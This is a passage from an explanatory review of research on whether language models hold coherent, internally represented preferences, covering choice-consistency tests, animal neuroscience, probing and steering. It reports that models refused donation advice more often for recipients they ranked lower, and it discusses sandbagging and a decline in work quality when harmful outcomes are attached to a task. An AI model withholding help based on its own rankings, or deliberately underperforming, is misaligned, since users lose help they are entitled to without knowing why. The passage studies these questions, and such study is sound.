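The test is strict, because a curve fails if it dips even slightly at any step. Each curve has six steps, so if each step has an independent 95 per cent chance of going the right way, only 74 per cent of curves will pass. By the same rough calculation, GPT-5.4's pass rate of 41.3 per cent corresponds to getting about 86 per cent of the steps right. Each point is based on 20 answers, so a single changed answer can lower a model's rate from 50 to 45 per cent.

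A dip can also occur when the model's preferences are transitive. If a model picks an outcome over the alternative 95 per cent of the time, and an improved version 90 per cent of the time, it usually prefers both to the alternative. Thurstone's model allows this even when the improved version has a higher mean utility. Suppose the original's mean utility is 1 unit higher than the alternative's, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. The model picks the original 92 per cent of the time. If the improved version's mean is 1.2 units higher than the alternative's but its standard deviation is 1, the model picks it 86 per cent of the time. To find real cycles, we have to look for dips that cross 50 per cent.

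In another respect the test is lenient, because a flat curve passes. This is reasonable if the alternative is better than all seven versions, since the model should then reject them all. But a model can also score well by ignoring the improvements. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, yet only 58 per cent of its curves showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any model tested.

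Ajayi and colleagues therefore also checked whether knowing how good a version was helped to predict held-out choices, and it did for about 95 per cent of the sets. So the models respond to improvements in an outcome, but not consistently enough to preserve the full order. The researchers note that some neighbouring versions may be too similar for a model to tell apart, in which case some of the failures would be due to the questions.

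### Why the verdicts differ

Imagine a model that answers "A" to every question without reading it. The tests would describe it very differently:

| Test | Result for a model that always answers "A" |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues' fitted utilities | Indifferent between all outcomes |
| Buchanan and Foster's identical portfolios | The worst possible score |
| Tak and colleagues' completeness test | A violation on every question |
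| Ajayi and colleagues' curves | A pass on every curve, because all the curves are flat |

The researchers would notice the problem, since this model would pick the better version of an outcome only half the time. But the example shows that the results depend heavily on how the order of the options is handled. Averaging over both orders makes sense for finding out what a model prefers apart from its answering habits, but those habits are part of what we need to predict when someone asks a question once, in one order. Buchanan and Foster's near-perfect transitivity scores and their low scores for identical options describe the same models before and after this adjustment.

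The other main difference is between ranking a fixed list and responding sensibly to changes in it. Suppose we shuffled Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes and told a model to prefer whichever of two outcomes came first in the new order. Its choices would be transitive, and a utility function would fit them exactly, even if the model preferred $10 to $500,000. Because each outcome has its own utility, the fit doesn't require more of a good thing to be better. Ajayi and colleagues add that requirement, so they test a more restrictive version of the as-if claim.

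A model's choices will also form fewer cycles when the outcomes are far apart in value. Suppose a model compares three outcomes and its answers follow the logit. If it picks the better of two neighbouring outcomes 95 per cent of the time, its answers will form a cycle only 0.5 per cent of the time. If the outcomes are so close that it picks the better neighbour 60 per cent of the time, its answers will form a cycle 22 per cent of the time. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list will often be far apart, whereas Ajayi and colleagues deliberately created close ones. The same model could therefore do very well on one test and badly on the other.

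The papers disagree about the effect of size partly because they compare different models. Mazeika and colleagues tested models ranging from fewer than a billion parameters to 405 billion, and the smallest had trouble answering consistently. Ajayi and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from three versions of GPT-5.4. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size within such a family. Ajayi and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt that coherence keeps rising with capability, but they don't overturn the trend among weaker models.

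### From menus to games

All these studies offered a model fixed options, but the result of many real decisions also depends on what someone else does. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether preferences measured with fixed options carry over to games. They gave three models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, 15 economic questionnaires that asked them, for example, to divide money between themselves and someone else, or to give up money for an environmental cause. The models then played three games with a partner whose strategy the instructions disclosed.

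In one of the games, each player receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. If each token contributed returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner, the contributor loses 0.4 tokens for each one contributed, but the pair's total rises by 0.4. A player who cares equally about both payoffs should then contribute everything, and one who cares only about its own should contribute nothing.

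The researchers used the same utility function for the questionnaires and the games, with weights on the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment. They estimated these weights together with several sources of error, including shortsighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move, and random mistakes, because otherwise a model that failed to think ahead could have seemed selfish.

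In the questionnaires, all three models put about as much weight on the partner's payoff as on their own, but in the games the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. Concern for the environment was also much weaker in the games, by an amount that varied with the game and the model. Bad planning is unlikely to explain the difference, because the models still earned more for themselves than the questionnaires predicted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

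It is also unlikely that the method fails to detect generosity in games. When the researchers instructed the models to care only about others' payoffs, the average estimated share for the partner was 0.93 in the games, close to the intended value of 1. Some other instructions carried over less well. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in a game about preventing a collective loss, but only 0.42 in one about sharing a limited resource.

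Utilities fitted in one game helped to predict choices in the others, so the models' choices in games have some structure that the questionnaires did not capture. One explanation is that the models treat a game as something to win and a questionnaire as a request for a fair answer. If so, ten tokens in a game and ten tokens in a questionnaire are different outcomes for them, and we would need evidence about both before using one utility function to predict their choices in a new setting.

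## Testing whether a fitted utility is represented and guides other behaviour

A machine that looks up every answer in a table can make the same choices as one that calculates √x / 10 for each prize and multiplies it by the probability. Both are square-root agents by our definition, so we can't distinguish them by their choices among lotteries of up to $100, but we can by looking inside them. The calculating machine holds a number for each option and compares these numbers before it answers. If we found the number for one option and raised it, the machine would choose that option more often. In the lookup machine, we could only rewrite the answers one at a time.

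To go beyond the as-if claim for an animal or a language model, we need similar evidence that:

- some internal quantity tracks the fitted utilities, even when the agent's preferences change and the options stay the same;
- the agent normally uses this quantity to choose, so removing it disrupts its choices;
- raising the quantity for an option makes the agent choose that option more often; and
- the fitted utilities predict behaviour outside the questions used to fit them.

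A mentalist needs everything on the list. A behaviourist does not need the internal quantity, but still needs to know how far the predictions extend, because a utility function can fit the answers to a questionnaire without predicting other behaviour.

### Utility curves and dopamine

To look for such a quantity in monkeys, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, let two monkeys choose between a sure amount of juice and an even chance of two other amounts. They found certainty equivalents and used them to halve the utility scale repeatedly, as an experimenter would with a person. On one day, for example, a monkey found a sure 0.76 ml as good as an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml, which puts the utility of 0.76 ml halfway between the other two. Both monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were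 large, so their utility curves were steepest in the middle. The curves predicted the certainty equivalents of 12 new gambles, and their shape explained choices that the gambles' average amounts did not.

The researchers then recorded 83 dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that respond when a reward is better than the animal expected. This time the monkeys made no choices, but saw a cue for one of three gambles (0.1 or 0.4 ml of juice, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml) and then received one of the two amounts. The larger amount was always 0.15 ml above the gamble's average, so neurons that tracked the quantity of juice should have responded to it equally in all three gambles. But an extra 0.15 ml adds the most utility in the middle of the curve, and the response to 0.8 ml was about twice as strong as the response to 0.4 or 1.2 ml. Responses to the smaller amounts showed no such pattern across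 the neurons as a whole, perhaps because these cells fire so slowly at rest that their activity can't fall much.

Every gamble used to construct the curves gave even chances, so probability weighting could have distorted them, although it couldn't by itself have made the monkeys seek risk with small amounts and avoid it with large ones. The neurons' responses also followed the curve when juice arrived unexpectedly outside the task, where the monkeys had no stated probability to weight. This is good evidence that something in the brain tracks the fitted function, or at least its slope, but it doesn't show that the monkeys use this signal to choose. A later review, *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, treats the effect of these signals on behaviour as a question for future research.

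### Changing a monkey's values

Other researchers have altered the activity of neurons during choices. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* that we can't verify from behaviour alone that an agent computes and compares values. They applied electric current to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes where some neurons respond to the value of each offer, while monkeys chose between two juices offered one after the other in varying amounts. A low current raised the value of individual offers and biased choices in a predictable direction. A high current made choices more variable.

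The high current might have spread to other regions, so Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, repeated the experiment with much weaker currents. They described the choices with a random utility model:

P(choose B) = Φ(η ln(q/ρ))

Here q is the number of drops of juice B offered for each drop of A, ρ is the number that would make the monkey indifferent, and η measures how sensitive the monkey is to the difference. I have left out a term for the order of the offers. The weak current left ρ almost unchanged. It lowered η, but only when applied during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two. If ρ is 2 and the monkey is offered three drops of B for one of A, lowering η from 3 to 2 would reduce its chance of taking B from 89 to 79 per cent. The current therefore made the comparison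 noisier, rather than changing how much an offer was worth as in the earlier experiment. Response times and error rates hardly changed, so the monkeys had probably not just lost interest.

Results from rodents conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats and found no effect on their choices. They had earlier found no effect for the outer part. The same treatment disrupted a different behaviour, which showed that the inactivation had worked. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off a nearby area and found that choices became erratic. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, also found that rats needed part of the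 region to make economic decisions. The tasks and the exact areas differed, which may explain the disagreement.

None of these experiments covers the whole list. The dopamine study measured von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities but didn't alter the neurons' activity. The monkeys in the stimulation experiments chose between known amounts of juice rather than lotteries, so the values the current changed might not have been von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Together, though, the two lines of work are strong evidence that a monkey's utility function is more than a theorist's description of its choices.

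### Reading utilities from a language model

Researchers can record all the internal activity of an open language model, but not of a brain. Mazeika and colleagues used *linear probes*, formulas that multiply each number in the model's activity by a fitted weight and add up the results. They trained the probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted to each outcome separately. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models represent utilities internally.

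But we may be able to calculate a quantity from a model's activity even if the model never calculates it. To understand the phrase "1,000 people in Japan are saved", a model has to represent the number and the country. If its choices fit the formula a ln N + b, a probe can predict them by giving weight a to a signal for ln N and weight b to a signal for Japan. The probe then adds the signals, but the model may never do so and may reach its answers in another way.

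Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for evidence that would rule this out. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to carry out, and fitted a utility to each task. A probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. To see how much they could predict from the content of the tasks alone, the researchers also trained a probe on a separate model that only converts text into numbers, and its predictions were worse.

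They then changed the preferences and kept the tasks the same. Gemma's probe normally scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks higher, while the text-only probe still scored the harmless ones higher. Telling a model that it adored cheese raised the scores of tasks about cheese, in line with the change in its choices. So the probe tracks more than the topic of a task. But it may track something broader than preference, because it also scored true statements higher than false ones. The model might represent true statements as better, or the probe might detect something like general approval.

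### Why output scores are not enough

A language model's internal scores for possible next words certainly affect its choices, because it uses them to pick each word by the logit formula. Buchanan and Foster prove that picking words this way is exactly a random utility model. The probabilities are the same as if each possible next word had a utility equal to its score plus an extreme value error scaled by the temperature, and the model always picked the word with the highest utility.

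The proof is the derivation of the logit with scores in place of utilities, so it uses no facts about language models beyond the formula. The same description fits any device that picks at random among options with positive probabilities, if we use the logarithm of each probability as its score. For a weather simulator that produces rain 30 per cent of the time and sun 70 per cent, the scores are −1.20 and −0.36. At a temperature of 1, the simulator is a random utility maximiser with a higher utility for sun, but this doesn't show that it wants good weather. Similarly, a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" gives that word a high score because of what it has learned about the text, and we needn't suppose that it values Paris.

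The scores can also change with every prompt, so the identity does not restrict how choices in different situations relate to each other. To get such a restriction, Buchanan and Foster assume that the scores are a rescaled utility function plus a constant that depends on the prompt. They note that a model's architecture does not guarantee the axioms, which is why they tested them separately. The example with identical portfolios shows how the assumption can fail. The score is for the letter "A", so it reflects the model's tendency to answer "A" as well as anything the model has computed about the portfolio.

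Raising the score of "A" will make the model answer "A" more often, as it would for any sampler. A more informative experiment would change a quantity attached to the outcome itself before the model produces a letter.

### Steering a choice and removing a signal

Gilg and colleagues ran such an experiment by adding the probe's direction, a particular pattern of internal activity, to Gemma's processing of one task's text and subtracting it from the other's. As they increased the strength from its most negative setting to its most positive, the chance that Gemma chose the task they added it to rose from about 1 to 99 per cent. Random patterns of the same size had no effect. The probe's direction also controlled choices when Gemma was playing other characters, although they had found it using the model's default behaviour.

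The result may not apply to other models. The same methods produced no comparable swing in Qwen, even though the probe predicted utilities more accurately in Qwen than in Gemma. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, described only a weak effect in Gemma, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on how the researchers intervene. In the later experiments, steering worked best at an earlier stage of processing than where the probe generalised best.

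A direction that detects a concept in a language model cannot always be used to change that concept. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines how a model handles conflicting instructions, such as requests for both a bulleted and a numbered list. The direction that best separated the cases steered the model poorly and caused refusals and repetition. *BACH-V* (2026), a method for studying human values in language models, relies on the idea that the same direction can both detect and change a concept.

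Successful steering also doesn't show that a model normally uses the direction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested this in a text maze where a wind carries the model to a square worth either 15 points or −15. In some runs, the model is told three moves in advance where the wind will take it. The researchers found a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Adding it changed 3.8 per cent of the model's moves, compared with at most 1 per cent for each of eight random directions. But when they removed it, a measure of how much the model's moves differed after good and bad news fell only from 0.313 to 0.303.

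Training can change this. After the researchers trained the model to earn rewards in the maze, removing similar directions at three points reduced the difference by 19 per cent, compared with 2 per cent before. The direction also predicted the reward still to come much better. Even then, its reading for the same known result depended on whether the model had received a warning, which should not have mattered if the direction represented only the utility of the result.

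Li and colleagues studied good and bad outcomes in a maze rather than utilities fitted to a questionnaire, so their result doesn't refute the Gemma result. It does show how the Gemma result could be strengthened, by removing the preference direction and testing whether Gemma's unsteered choices become much less predictable from its fitted utilities. If they did, we would have good evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

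### From fixed questions to open ones

We can test whether a model's fitted utilities predict its other behaviour without knowing what happens inside it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

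This is well above chance if there are many options, since with ten paintings random answers would match 10 per cent of the time. The measure is also strict, because naming a painting that is almost as good as the favourite counts as a failure. But the old and new questions both ask the model to state a choice, so a model that had learned which paintings people admire most could give the same answer in both formats without the ranking affecting anything else it does.

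Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, used tasks that differed more from the original preference questions. They asked five models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred, and ranked the recipients from the answers. In separate conversations, they asked the models which recipient a user should donate to. The two rankings had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

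The question "which should I support?" is similar to "which do you prefer?", and the prompt may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences by acknowledging that the decision was subjective. It is more surprising that all five models refused more often to give donation advice about recipients they ranked lower. A user could therefore get less help without knowing why. The ranking may not directly cause the refusals, since a controversial organisation might both receive a low rank and trigger more refusals.

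Effects on the quality of work were much weaker. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the models that did better, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. The researchers found no significant effect on harder tasks that involved using tools, but they tested only ten recipients per model on these, so they could have missed a small effect. They note that they didn't directly measure *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

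### Promising a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferred outcomes motivate models to do better work. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices in four areas: political policies, and lives saved in different religious groups, countries and animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiments, most of the preferences were sensible, such as saving more lives over fewer and elephants over cockroaches.

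The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For one entry in each pair, the promised outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and for the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models judged the entries without being shown the promised outcomes.

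| Comparison | Wins for the entry named first, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct request for effort against no request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The confidence interval for the first comparison runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so there could be a small average effect, but it would be much smaller than the effect of asking for better work. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason first didn't help with the essays, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

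The direct request shows that the models could have written entries that the judges preferred. It may overstate how much more effort they could have made, since the requests also made the entries longer and the judges tended to favour longer entries. Attaching harmful outcomes to a task did make the work worse, and these outcomes would probably also have low fitted utilities. But Zhou and Ackerman chose them because developers had probably trained the models to avoid such causes, so the decline may be a mild form of refusal rather than a response to the models' own rankings.

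### Preferring an outcome without working harder for it

A failed incentive doesn't prove that the preference is absent. Suppose Ruth can put extra effort into a competition entry. Let q be her probability that the sponsor will keep its promise, d the amount by which extra effort raises her chance of winning, and G the utility she gains if the sponsor pays. If she maximises expected utility, she will make the effort only if

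q × d × G > the cost of the effort in utility

Suppose G = 1, d = 0.2 and working harder lowers her utility by 0.05. She works harder if q is 0.9, because the expected gain is 0.18, but not if q is 0.1, because the gain is then only 0.02. Her preference for the outcome is the same in both cases. A language model that treats the sponsor as fictional could likewise rank the outcomes sincerely and still ignore the offer.

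It isn't clear whether effort has any downside for a model. If it has none, a model that gives the promise any chance of being kept should do its best for every outcome it ranks as better than nothing. That would explain why the models worked equally well for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, since saving a few lives is still good. But it wouldn't explain why directly asking for effort made a large difference. So the models either gave the promise no weight, had some reason to hold back, or didn't adjust their work to its expected results.

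The last of these possibilities is familiar in people. A surgeon may strongly prefer one charity to another, and donate accordingly, without operating any better when a successful operation earns money for the favourite, because professional habits determine how carefully the surgeon works. Slama and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training could similarly make models try equally hard whoever benefits. They also consider whether the rankings reflect only associations learned from text. Comparing models with different amounts of helpfulness training could help to distinguish these explanations, because if the training suppresses an existing motive, the motive should show more clearly in models that have had less training of this kind.

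But if we assume that a model disbelieves every incentive it ignores, no behaviour could count against the fitted utilities, just as no choice could when we were free to relabel the outcomes. We need separate evidence about what the model believes. Abels and colleagues make a related point about games, where a player may cooperate because it cares about its partner, hopes to get something back, or has misjudged what the partner will do.

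*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a way to separate beliefs from utilities in medical decisions. One prompt changes how bad each kind of mistake is, and another supplies the probability for a particular case. If the fitted model is right, changing only its utilities should predict the effect of the first prompt, and changing only its beliefs should predict the effect of the second. Researchers could test promised outcomes in the same way, by varying how reliable the sponsor is and checking whether the promise influences the LLM more when the LLM has better reason to trust the sponsor.

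Researchers could also rule out differences in effort by giving a model a real budget and letting it send the money to either of two charities. Both payments would take the same effort, so a model that believed the money was real would have no reason to choose the charity it ranked lower.
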